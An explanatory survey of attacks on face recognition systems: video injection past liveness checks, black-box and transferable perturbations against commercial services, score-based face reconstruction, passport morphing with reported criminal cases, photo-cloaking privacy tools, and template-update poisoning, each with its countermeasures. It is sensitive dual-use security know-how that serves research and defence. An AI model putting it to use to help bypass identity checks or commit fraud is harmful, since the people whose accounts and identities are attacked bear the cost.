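In an injection attack, someone feeds the app a file or video stream in place of the camera's images. A liveness check that analyzes only the images may receive a convincing video of a real, moving face. To detect these attacks, developers try to verify that the images came from a physical camera on an untampered phone, and look for traces of editing. Some also ask the user for an unpredictable response, such as turning the head on request. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing injection detection that is separate from the standards on masks and photos.

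Injection also gives the attacker exact control of every pixel, so the nearly invisible perturbations that fail in front of a camera become possible again. But anyone who can inject a video can usually choose one of the victim, which needs no perturbation. A perturbation would mainly help an attacker whose fake video looks alive but doesn't match the victim closely enough.

Many practical weaknesses are in the software around the network. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2023) reported security flaws in 11 of 18 software kits that developers use to add face recognition to mobile apps. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) examines apps in which the phone takes the pictures and a server checks them. It says earlier research focused on whether the models resist perturbations and neglected the design of the verification procedure.

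Attempt limits mainly protect against attackers who need many tries. Face ID asks for the passcode after five failed matches. If a random stranger has a one-in-a-million chance on each try, the chance of success within five tries is about one in 200,000. The limit also hampers an attacker who refines a pattern by testing it on the phone itself. It helps much less against a method that already works fairly often. An attack that succeeds once in six tries has about a 60% chance of succeeding within five, if the tries are independent. Tries with the same glasses on the same face are probably not independent, so the real chance may be lower.

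An attempt limit only works if the attacker can't reset or bypass it. Chen and He (2023), in *BRUTEPRINT*, note that liveness checks and attempt limits had nearly eliminated the known ways of fooling phone fingerprint readers with fake fingers. They then bypassed the limit, intercepted the fingerprint images and automated the guessing. Fingerprint readers are a different technology, but the attempt counter in a face system is also software and can have bugs.

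### Do criminals use perturbations?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that most real attackers do not compute gradients to fool a model. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from a computed perturbation.

They also examined about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector had classified with low confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the criminals had used tricks known for decades. Similarly, the teams that came first and third in a 2021 anti-phishing contest relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

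Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to cost. A criminal wants money or access and will choose the cheapest method that works, and a real system has many parts besides the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, also criticise research that studies a model apart from the system around it. Apruzzese and colleagues' examples come from phishing and spam, so they support the argument for face systems only by analogy.

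Two reports of attacks on deployed face checks do not mention computed perturbations. MITRE, an American research organisation that keeps a public list of attacks on AI systems, describes a fraud against a Chinese tax office that began in 2018. Two people bought photos and personal details, turned the photos into videos of moving faces, and fed these into the tax system's face check in place of the camera image. They issued fake invoices and took about $77 million. In 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, phone malware that collected face videos and identity documents from victims in Thailand. Group-IB believed that thieves used them to make deepfakes and get into bank accounts.

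Simple methods have also worked in demonstrations on phones. The Next Web's *Researchers break iPhone's FaceID by putting modified glasses on unconscious people* (2019) describes how Tencent researchers stuck tape on the lenses of a pair of glasses and put them on the phone's owner. The glasses contained no computed pattern, and because the face was the owner's, the tape only had to bypass the check for attention. Among the attacks on commercial phones and apps described here, only RealAI's, which was a company test, is reported to have used a perturbation.

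*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds the same thing in a wider set of supposedly real-world cases. In many, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who would do so for gain. In another area of security, software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence, and adds that real attackers can't see the model's gradients.

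That last reason is weaker for faces, because anyone can download a good face network and use it to compute a pattern. Attackers may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker could change the input at random and keep whatever works. A criminal who tries on different glasses until a phone unlocks is using a crude version of this method, though investigators would not call it a gradient attack.

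The effort an attack takes can also change. Photos are an easy attack only while liveness checks accept them, and RealAI warned that its method would become much easier to use if someone published the code. Better liveness checks could therefore make perturbations more attractive, although a criminal who can inject a deepfake still has a simpler option.

The lack of recorded cases is also better evidence about account theft than about avoiding recognition. When someone steals money through a bank's face check, the victim complains and investigators look at how it happened. But usually nobody notices when a camera fails to recognise someone on a watchlist, and if they do, the failure looks like an ordinary miss. So criminals probably use simpler methods to get into accounts, but nobody knows how often people use perturbations to avoid recognition. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their 2023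 presentation on whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

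## Attacks on systems whose model is hidden, from 2019

Companies that sell face recognition as an online service don't publish their networks. A customer uploads two photos and receives a similarity score, but never sees the parameters an attacker would need to compute a perturbation directly. Customers can also choose a stricter threshold where mistakes would be more serious. Amazon's Rekognition scores pairs from 0 to 100 with a default threshold of 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for police work. Most early attacks on face recognition assumed full access to the network, so it was reasonable to expect secrecy and a strict threshold to protect a commercial service.

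The protection from hiding a model depends on what the system returns. An attacker who gets no feedback has to compute the perturbation on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the target. If the system returns only a yes or no, as a phone does by unlocking or staying locked, the attacker can test whether each change worked. A similarity score is more informative because it also shows how close a failed attempt came.

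### Yes-or-no answers, 2019

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested an attack that uses only the system's yes-or-no answers. A slightly altered photo of the attacker almost always gets a "no", which gives no hint about what to change next. The attack therefore starts from a photo of the target, which the system accepts. It makes small random changes that move the picture towards the attacker's photo, and keeps only those the system still accepts. The final picture looks like the attacker but still matches the target.

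Undirected random changes would almost never help, because in a space of tens of thousands of colour values a random direction is nearly at right angles to the useful one. Dong and colleagues saved queries by biasing the changes towards the attacker's photo and favouring the parts of the picture where earlier changes had worked. The table shows the typical change per colour value, in grey levels out of 255, for impersonation against ArcFace. (The figures are root mean squares, calculated from the published averages over 500 pairs.)

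| Queries | Earlier "boundary" attack | Dong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 36 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 24 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With enough queries, an attacker can find an almost invisible perturbation without seeing the network. Tencent's commercial service was harder to attack. With 10,000 queries allowed per pair of photos, the typical change was still about 13 grey levels, eight times as large as on ArcFace. However, the researchers tested only ten pairs and chose the threshold themselves, counting any score above 90 as a "yes".

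Amazon and Microsoft charged about $0.001 per comparison in 2020, so the attack's ten thousand queries would have cost about $10. The number of attempts is a bigger obstacle. A phone that asks for a passcode after five failures stops this attack completely, and an online provider can easily notice thousands of queries about the same pair of faces.

### Why a perturbation works on another network

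Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, therefore looked for attacks that need no queries. They trained networks on four photo collections, computed perturbations of up to 10 grey levels on one network (the substitute), and tested them on the others. Some perturbations pushed a photo towards one of the people in the substitute's training set, as an attack on a classifier would. Others pushed the photo's embedding towards the target's embedding. When the substitute was trained on VGGFace2 and the other network on CASIA-WebFace, the class attack succeeded for 32% of pairs and the embedding attack for 66%.

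Their explanation is that the list of training people differs from one network to the next, while the embedding spaces have more in common. This makes sense because face networks all learn to separate people by distance, even if their coordinates are completely different. Rotating all the embeddings together around the sphere changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, and the nearest-anchor rule uses only distances.

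Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Face-Off*, expressed the idea as an inequality. Their version compares the two networks' embeddings directly, which is awkward because the two networks they checked it on produce 128 and 512 numbers. A version that uses only distances avoids the problem. Suppose the substitute and the hidden network never disagree by more than η about the distance between an image and the right anchor. If a perturbation increases that distance by r on the substitute, then:

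increase on the hidden network ≥ r − 2η

The perturbation moves the photo away from its anchor on both networks whenever r is greater than 2η. This is also why attackers who can't see the network use larger perturbations than they would need with full access, because with a larger r the attack can still work when the two networks disagree more.

A perturbation made on a substitute network may fail on the hidden one. Networks agree about ordinary photos because they learned the same task, but the attacker chooses the perturbation for its effect on the substitute, and it may exploit a quirk that the hidden network doesn't share. With the least favourable pair of photo collections, only 5% of Zhong and Deng's basic perturbations transferred. Their method, DFANet, randomly switches off parts of the substitute at each step, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different networks. Two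 earlier techniques raised the transfer rate from 5% to 50%, and adding DFANet raised it to 64%.

They also tried impersonation on Face++, a commercial service that tells customers which threshold gives which false match rate. With perturbations computed on three substitute models, 88% of the altered photos passed at the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and 74% passed at the threshold for 1 in 100,000. The stricter threshold accepts a hundredth as many strangers, but it stopped only about a sixth of the attacks that had passed the looser one.

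### TALFW, a test set that needs no queries

To let others repeat the test, Zhong and Deng altered 4,069 photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild and published the result as TALFW (Transferable Adversarial LFW). They chose the photos to cover as many as possible of the standard 6,000 pairs, and submitted each pair to four commercial services once. These are the shares of pairs that each system judged correctly:

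| System | Original photos | TALFW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 70.9% |
| Baidu | 97.7% | 72.1% |
| Face++ | 97.0% | 73.9% |
| ArcFace, large public version | 99.8% | 63.5% |

Half of the pairs show the same person, so a system that always output "match" would score 50%. The four services lost between 49% (Face++) and 61% (Amazon) of their accuracy above that baseline. Combining the scores of all four gave only 72.3% accuracy, which suggests that they tended to fail on the same pairs. Yang and colleagues' results for Microsoft and Tencent, from the same year, also show that hiding the model gave little protection by itself.

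TALFW is still useful for testing defences. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that networks trained on attacked photos did hardly better on it than undefended ones. Zhong and Deng had found that such training raised scores from 54% to 82%, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how developers do the training.

### The same photos two years later

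A provider can replace its network at any time, which could stop old perturbations from working. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether they last with Face-Off, a privacy tool that alters the face in a photo before the user posts it on social media. In August 2018 they altered photos of Matt Damon, using Leonardo DiCaprio as the target, and submitted them to Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When they submitted the same files again in August 2020, the photos still evaded recognition on all three services, though to varying degrees.

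They concluded that the providers had added no defences. But an ineffective defence would have produced much the same results, and the repeated test used only one pair of celebrities. The threshold did not unduly favour the attack, because the researchers counted a success only when the score fell below 50 out of 100. The same photos would have evaded recognition more easily at Amazon's default of 80.

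Enlarging a finished perturbation by a constant factor made it transfer better but also made it more visible. Even so, it was hard to keep the right person out of the top few candidates. In one test with six celebrities and perturbations enlarged fivefold, the right person was still in the top three in 54% of cases on Face++, 55% on Amazon and 16% on Microsoft.

### Edited portraits, June 2026

More recent attacks make natural-looking changes to the face instead of adding faint noise. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to edit a photo until several substitute networks matched it with a chosen target. A short text description of the target guides details such as hair, and a mask confines the edits to the face. For each test, they computed the edit on three of four networks and measured whether the withheld one accepted the result.

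On average, 85.9% of the edited photos passed as the target, ranging from 63.4% on FaceNet to about 96% on MobileFace. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 82.9%, and an older one that adds noise reached 50.0%. The edits mostly changed broad features such as the jawline. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 10 grey levels over the whole picture, so the attack relies more on the result looking plausible than on the change being too small to see.

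The threshold was very loose. Its nominal false match rate was 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 in NIST's strictest one-to-one tests, and in practice 4.3% of the unedited photos already passed as the target. Ahmadieh and Karimian also submitted 100 pairs from each of two photo collections to Face++, but reported the spread of the scores instead of the share that passed a threshold. *Adv-TGD* is therefore good evidence that natural-looking edits transfer, but provides little evidence about services with strict thresholds.

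### What a hundred scores reveal, 2024 and 2026

Another kind of attack uses similarity scores to first estimate where the target's anchor lies. On the circle used earlier, suppose a hidden anchor has cosine similarity 0.5 with a known point at 0 degrees. The anchor must then be at 60 or −60 degrees. A second score, against a known point at 90 degrees, would be 0.87 if the anchor is at 60 degrees and −0.87 if it is at −60. An embedding of 512 numbers has far more dimensions, so locating the anchor exactly would take many more scores, but an approximate location may be enough to pass a threshold.

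The attacker knows where the query images lie in a substitute network's space, but not in the hidden network's. The estimated embedding is still useful because the two networks arrange faces in a similar geometry, which also helps perturbations transfer. Another network then turns the estimated embedding into a picture of a face.

Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, showed that an attack could succeed with only 100 scores. Earlier attacks of this kind repeatedly adjusted an image in response to the scores, and needed more than 50,000. The 2024 attack fixed all its queries in advance, and succeeded more than 20% of the time against Amazon and more than 96% of the time against CosFace, a public network. Methods that repeatedly adjust one image have also improved, but the one in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface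 Space* (2025) still uses about 20,000 queries.

At strict thresholds the 2024 attack almost always failed. In August 2026 Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, traced this to three sources of error. The two networks' geometries differ somewhat, 100 scores capture only part of an embedding's position, and the generated picture doesn't land exactly on the estimate. They reduced all three without using more queries per person. The table shows how often Amazon's service accepted the resulting images as the target, for photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild:

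| Amazon threshold | 2024 attack, repeated in 2026 | 2026 attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 (default) | 21.1% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 9.3% | 99.8% |
| 99 (recommended for police) | 0.3% | 92.8% |

At the threshold of 99, the new attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on a harder photo collection with side views and 96.9% of the time on another with large age gaps. The researchers used a version of the service that Amazon had announced in December 2023. The budget of 100 queries excludes some preparatory comparisons that an attacker makes once per service, without involving any target.

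This is the strongest evidence against the old belief because the attackers knew nothing about Amazon's network and had no photo of the target, and the threshold was the one Amazon recommends for its most sensitive uses.

### Why the strict threshold failed

On three public networks that the researchers treated as hidden, the attack succeeded 32.63% to 89.27% of the time at an estimated false match rate of one in a million. The thresholds at that rate were cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.55, so the systems accepted any embedding within about 56 to 59 degrees of the anchor. Strangers' embeddings are usually close to 90 degrees away and very rarely fall inside that range by chance, but an attacker who has worked out roughly where the anchor lies can aim for that range.

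Raising the threshold also rejects genuine users, in some cases before it rejects the attacker. These are the shares of images that two of the public networks accepted at the threshold for one in a million:

| Network | Photos | Genuine pairs accepted | Attack images accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-KPRPE | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| ViT-KPRPE | Front and side views | 53.1% | 37.2% |
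| ViT-KPRPE | Different ages | 32.0% | 50.3% |
| TopoFR | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 97.2% | 89.3% |
| TopoFR | Front and side views | 60.1% | 93.1% |
| TopoFR | Different ages | 58.6% | 93.5% |

When the genuine photos were years apart, both networks accepted the attacker's images more often than they accepted a second photo of the right person. A genuine photo differs from the anchor in age, pose and lighting, whereas the attacker tries to match the anchor directly.

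The thresholds are uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated them by repeatedly comparing photos of 4,096 people, which gives about 8.4 million pairs of strangers, so the one-in-a-million threshold depends on about eight pairs. For ViT-KPRPE, the threshold rose from 0.30 at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 to 0.52 at one in a million. A few photos of one person filed under two names could cause such a jump. If so, the true threshold is lower, and the networks reject fewer genuine users and the attack succeeds more often than the table shows. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on both networks with the photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild.

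The attack's success also varied with the network. ViT-KPRPE, which differs from the substitute in its design, training photos and loss, was the hardest to attack. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on the substitute itself and more often on TopoFR. The researchers attribute this to TopoFR's embeddings being concentrated in fewer directions, so that 100 scores capture more of their position.

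### A new face is not a small perturbation

Kim and colleagues' attack builds a picture from scratch, with no original photo to stay close to and no budget ε. Its success therefore doesn't show how far a network's embedding moves when an image changes slightly. A network with a very small Lipschitz constant could still accept such a picture, because the kind of certificate derived earlier covers only images close to a given photo.

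The attack shows that many different-looking pictures can lie within the accepted range of one anchor. Kim and colleagues note that the faces in their attack barely resemble the targets, yet some scored higher than real second photos of the same people. A human reviewer who compared the pictures would probably notice the mismatch, but an edit designed to be invisible is harder to spot. The study is also indirect evidence about small perturbations, since similar geometry in separately trained networks is one reason perturbations transfer between them.

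### Countermeasures and what they assume

The attack works only if the system returns scores, allows about 100 queries about the same enrolled person, and accepts image files. A defender can remove any of these conditions.

Hiding the scores is the simplest defense. Kim and colleagues don't consider it a full solution, because developers and other insiders may still see the raw responses. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates* (2025) also shows that an attacker who can submit enough faces can recover an anchor's embedding just from whether each face was accepted or rejected, and that faces built from it pass more than 98% of the time. Hiding the scores therefore mainly increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, and works best with a limit on attempts.

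Rounding the scores is a weaker version of the same idea. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) found that rounding did not stop an attack that gradually evolves a face image. Returning a score only when the faces match may be more effective. The 100-query attack relies mostly on scores for faces that don't match, so it would lose most of its information, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

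A limit on attempts works well if it applies to each enrolled person. Against Amazon at a threshold of 99, success stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply, so a limit of five or ten would be far below what an attacker needs. At the lower thresholds, 60 queries were nearly always enough. Providers can also look for suspicious sequences of queries, such as the near-identical images produced by an attack that keeps adjusting one image. Attacks whose queries are fixed in advance don't produce this pattern. Neither defense affects a perturbation that transfers on the first attempt.

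Kim and colleagues submitted files directly and did not test liveness checks. An attacker would also have to get past those checks on a service that accepts only live camera images, but not on one that accepts uploaded photos.

Developers can also change the network so that attacks built on public substitutes work less well against it. One existing training method, which spreads embeddings more evenly over the sphere, cut the attack's success to 41.3%, compared with 84.9% and 89.3% on two undefended networks of the same design. A second defence, based on a suggestion in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), trains networks to remain accurate at tighter thresholds. It cut success to 0.13%, by far the best result of any defence in the study. But the attackers used the same substitute throughout, and an attacker who knew about the defence could train a substitute in the same way.

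## Photos altered before they become reference samples, from 2020

The attacks described so far change only the probe. The nearest-anchor rule compares the probe's embedding with that of a stored photo, the anchor, so moving either one can change the answer, although operators tended to treat the stored photos as the safe part of the system. An altered anchor affects every later search for that person, rather than the single search affected by an altered probe.

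On the circle used earlier, Anna's anchor is at 0 degrees and Boris's is at 60. Suppose Anna alters her photo before it enters the gallery, so that its embedding lands at 150 degrees. The table shows the name the system gives to each of four later, unaltered photos.

| Anna's anchor | Anna at −20° | Anna at 0° | Anna at 20° | Boris at 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine, at 0° | Anna | Anna | Anna | Boris |
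| Altered, at 150° | Boris | Boris | Boris | Boris |

If the system has a threshold and Boris's anchor is too far away, it reports no match instead. Either way, it fails to identify Anna, no matter what she is wearing or which camera takes the picture.

### One passport for two people

The earliest well-known attack on anchors aimed to make one anchor match two people. In *The Magic Passport*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) describe how a wanted criminal who can't travel on his own passport could get help from a friend. The two blend their portraits into a single picture, called a morph, and the friend applies for a passport with it. The morph looks enough like the friend that the official accepts it and the friend receives a genuine passport. At an automated gate, the criminal's live face then matches the photo in the passport's chip. According to the University of Bologna's *Face morphing*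 page, the group was the first to demonstrate that face recognition systems are very sensitive to this attack.

The geometry makes this unsurprising. Suppose the embeddings a and b of the two portraits are at right angles, as strangers' embeddings usually are, and the morph's embedding m lies exactly halfway between them. For a live photo with embedding p:

p·m = (p·a + p·b) / √2

If the live photo has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its owner's portrait and 0 with the other person's, its similarity with the morph is 0.44. That passes a loose threshold such as 0.28 but fails a strict one such as 0.52. An accomplice who looks similar makes the attack easier. If the two portraits have a similarity of 0.3 with each other, and the live photo has 0.31 with the accomplice's, the similarity with the morph rises to 0.58, which passes both thresholds. A real morph won't fall exactly halfway between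 the two portraits, but the attack only needs the similarity to pass the threshold.

The formula also suggests why better face recognition hasn't solved the problem. If a network gives genuine pairs a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.62, the first result rises from 0.44 to 0.57. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, Mei Ngan of NIST reported in 2022 that more accurate algorithms tended to be particularly vulnerable to morphs. Four years later, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* described Ngan's results for five leading developers. Their algorithms missed far fewer genuine pairs than seven years earlier but resisted morphs little better, if at all.

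Unlike computed perturbations, morphs have a record of criminal use. An official from Slovenia's interior ministry described cases from 2020 in which several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates with morphed passports. A Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers hoped for refugee status in Canada and had paid €15,000 to €30,000 each. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, say that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

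### Detecting a morph

A single-image detector searches the suspect photo alone for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with one known to be genuine, usually a live picture from the border gate.

In July 2020, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1 in 100 unmorphed photos, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020). One detector, from Bologna, missed only 5% of morphs made with Bologna's own methods. Its miss rate rose sharply when the testers printed and scanned the same pictures, as happens to photos in many postal applications.

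According to NIST, by August 2025 the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on, but could catch well under 40% of morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors, which compare the photo with a second one, caught 72% to 90% across different types of software. They are more consistent because they mostly compare identities instead of looking for the traces that one program leaves. But a passport office handling a first application has no second photo to compare.

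In 2026, Ngan gave the example of a detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1 genuine photo in 100. If morphs were rare, most of its alarms would be false. If 1 application in 10,000 contained a morph, a million applications would contain 100. The detector would flag 72 of them along with about 10,000 genuine photos, so reviewers would find one morph in about 140 alarms. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

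Passport offices can also look for morphs with the search systems they already have. When someone renews a passport, the new photo should bring up that person's old photos with very high scores. A morph tends to bring up one or both of the blended people with high but reduced scores, and two different people near the top of the list strongly suggest fraud.

Keeping morphs out in the first place is safer. Ngan and Grother recommend taking the photo in person in front of an official, or having certified photographers send it directly to the agency. Their advice isn't binding, but Germany has changed its law. Activists there put a morph into a passport in 2018, and a law passed in 2020 ended the practice of bringing a printed portrait. Since May 2025, applicants have had their picture taken at the office or by a registered photographer who transmits it securely. Such rules don't affect morphs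 in passports issued earlier, which can remain valid for up to ten years.

### Cloaking photos before a company collects them

By 2020 companies were building galleries without people's permission. Clearview AI, for example, had collected more than 3 billion photos from the internet, and its customers could search them for a face. People can't control the pictures a street camera later takes of them, but they can alter the photos they post, so several research groups proposed "cloaking" photos by adding a faint perturbation before posting them, so that a company stores an anchor in the wrong place.

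Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented the best-known tool. It picks a person whose embeddings are very different from the user's and uses that person's photo t as a landmark. For each of the user's photos x, it searches for the change δ that solves:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖, with the visible difference at most ρ

The visible difference is calculated with a standard measure of structural change in an image, and ρ was 0.007. The landmark person does not have to be in the company's gallery. The cloak works as long as someone else's anchor is closer to the user's real face than the user's own cloaked anchor is, which is more likely in a large gallery. In one test, protection rose from 68% with two people in the system to over 99% with more than six.

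Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, even when the company's network differed from the one used to compute the cloaks. They computed the cloaks on networks trained to resist perturbations, because these cloaks transferred better. They also uploaded 50 cloaked photos of one team member to the services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then tested 32 ordinary photos. None of the services recognised the person. When the cloaks were computed on an ordinary network instead, protection was 100% on Microsoft, 34% on Amazon and zero on Face++.

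Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, thought these tests were too easy, because a gallery of 50 photos is tiny and police often look through a list of candidates, not just the first. Their tool, LowKey, pushes the photo's embedding as far as possible from the original on four networks at once, without using a landmark, and penalises visible changes. It does this both with and without blurring the altered photo. The blurring makes the perturbation smoother, so it still works if a company filters the image.

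They cloaked the gallery photos of 100 celebrities out of 530 and searched for them with unaltered photos. Amazon's gallery also contained photos from a collection of a million strangers' pictures. The table shows how often each service found the right person:

| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery photos | Cloaked with LowKey | Cloaked with Fawkes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
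| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 0.6% | 77.5% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 2.4% | 94.9% |

Fawkes barely affected the list of 50 candidates that a police analyst might see. LowKey's result is the strongest evidence that cloaking can work on the day the photo goes online, and it is remarkable because the tool's makers had no access to either company's network.

### A posted photo can't adapt

The company chooses its network after the user has chosen the cloak. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this order decides the outcome in the company's favour. Someone wearing patterned glasses can change the pattern when the system changes, but a user can't alter a cloaked photo that a company has already saved. The cloak must therefore defeat every network the company may use for as long as the face stays recognisable, because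 the company needs only one that resists it.

They tested this with the nearest-anchor rule itself. In each experiment, they cloaked all the gallery photos of one of 530 celebrities, then searched with unaltered photos of that person. They repeated this for 20 people. Against an ordinary network, the cloaks caused errors in 55% to 77% of searches, compared with 8% for people without cloaks.

A company can respond by training on cloaked photos. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anybody can run them on thousands of faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did so for up to 265 people and trained a network to give each person's original and cloaked photos similar embeddings. Other people who used the tools were then no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector told cloaked photos from ordinary ones with 99.8% accuracy. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos, and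 the police could use it to find out who was trying to hide.

Training a network to resist perturbations often reduces its accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured a loss of 11.91 percentage points in one such test, and a company might not accept such a loss to identify a few cloak users. But a cloak can't change in response to the new network, so it is much easier to resist than an attacker who can adapt. The company can also keep its most accurate network and run a second, more robust one only when the first finds no close match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried this and lost no accuracy on ordinary photos.

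A company that knows nothing about cloaks may be able to defeat them just by waiting for a newer recognition network. The first version of Fawkes, which had about 500,000 downloads, worked only against the network it was designed for. A stronger version released in April 2021 worked against several older networks but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. Upgrading didn't help people who had already posted photos with the old version. When half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half the new one, a network that the new cloak alone defeated every time had an error rate of only 6%.

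The evidence for waiting is weaker for LowKey. It still worked against MagFace and failed only against a network the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Their first face-recognition version lost most of CLIP's resistance to LowKey, so they blended its parameters with those of the original CLIP. The blended network made errors in 16% of searches for LowKey users and about 8% of ordinary searches. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' photos of Matt Damon also still evaded three commercial services after two years. Old perturbations therefore don't stop working after a fixed time, but a company that keeps the photos can try again with each new network.

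A broader test on ordinary images supports the trend. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used four networks from 2015 or earlier to compute perturbations of up to 16 grey levels. A network from December 2015 had the right label among its top five guesses for only 36% of the altered images. A network from October 2020 did so for 86% of them, compared with 97% of unaltered images.

### One ordinary photo is enough

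A more immediate problem is that cloaking can fail under the nearest-anchor rule if the gallery holds even one uncloaked photo of the person. Suppose the gallery holds nine cloaked photos of Anna at 150 degrees on the circle and one ordinary photo, posted by a friend, at 5 degrees. Her next photo, at 0 degrees, is nearest to the ordinary one, so the system names her correctly despite the nine cloaked photos.

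A system that averages each person's photos into one anchor would be easier to fool. Anna's average would lie at about 146 degrees, and Boris's anchor at 60 would be closer. Shan and colleagues mostly tested systems that train a classifier on all of a person's photos, which is more like averaging, but even then protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the photos were uncloaked. They suggested opening a second account under another name and filling it with pictures altered to resemble the user's real embeddings. This kept protection above 87% while fewer than 31% of the user's photos were uncloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that, with the nearest-anchor rule, a single uncloaked photo broke the protection.

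Most adults have photos online that predate any cloaking tool. A company could use only pictures from before 2020, although this wouldn't work for people who were children then.

### Answers since 2021, and a cloak from 2026

Fawkes's developers had conceded from the start that it wasn't future-proof, but they expected cloaks to improve along with face recognition. Better cloaks protect only photos that people haven't posted yet. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mentioned that giving each user a secret random element could make it harder for companies to train against a tool, because learning to resist one person's cloak wouldn't help with another's. They called designing such a cloak an open problem, and the cloak would still fail if a later network happened to resist it.

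Newer tools have concentrated on making altered photos look better and work against networks they were not computed on. *Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues at Samsung, 2026) generates a face with the same pose and style as the user's but a slightly different identity, and uses it to choose a direction for the perturbation. It confines the change to the face and allows up to 16 grey levels per colour value, though the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 5. The researchers computed each cloak on three networks and tested it on a fourth. On 930 pairs of celebrity photos, the recognition system failed to rank the person's other photo first in 95.0% of cases and left it out of the top five in 89.6%.

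These rates are better than those of the older tools in the same comparison, but the four networks are public research models, and one of them, FaceNet, dates from 2015. Nobody had retrained them on Phantom's output, so the figures, like LowKey's, describe how a cloak performs before recognition systems adapt to it. They don't show how Phantom would do against the proprietary algorithms that lead NIST's tests.

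Simple filtering may also weaken some cloaks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) studied software that replaces faces to protect privacy. They found that removing fine detail from the image reduced the effect of adversarial noise on the embeddings. Cherepanova and colleagues had found that blurring defeated perturbations computed without blur, but not those produced by LowKey.

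A cloak may still stop a stalker who uses an old, free network and never updates it. But it is a poor reason to post a photo that one would otherwise keep private, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cloaks will lead people to post such photos. They see legal limits on face recognition as the only lasting protection.

### Anchors that change after enrolment

Faces age, and people grow beards or change their glasses, so some systems update their anchors by adding accepted probes to the stored template. Apple says Face ID can also add a probe that failed to match, if its score was fairly close and the person then enters the passcode. Updating keeps the anchor close to the genuine user's current appearance, but it also gives an attacker a way to move it.

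Suppose a system accepts any sample within 55 degrees of the anchor and sets the anchor to the average of all accepted samples. Anna has one photo at 0 degrees. Boris's ordinary face is at 90, so the system rejects him. He puts on patterned glasses that bring his embedding to 55 degrees, and the system accepts him and moves the anchor to 27.5. A second sample, at 82.5 degrees, moves it to about 46. Boris can now get in without the glasses, because his own face is only 44 degrees from the anchor. Anna is 46 degrees from it and still gets in, so she notices nothing. The anchor now matches both people, much like a morphed photo, but the system created it through its own updates.

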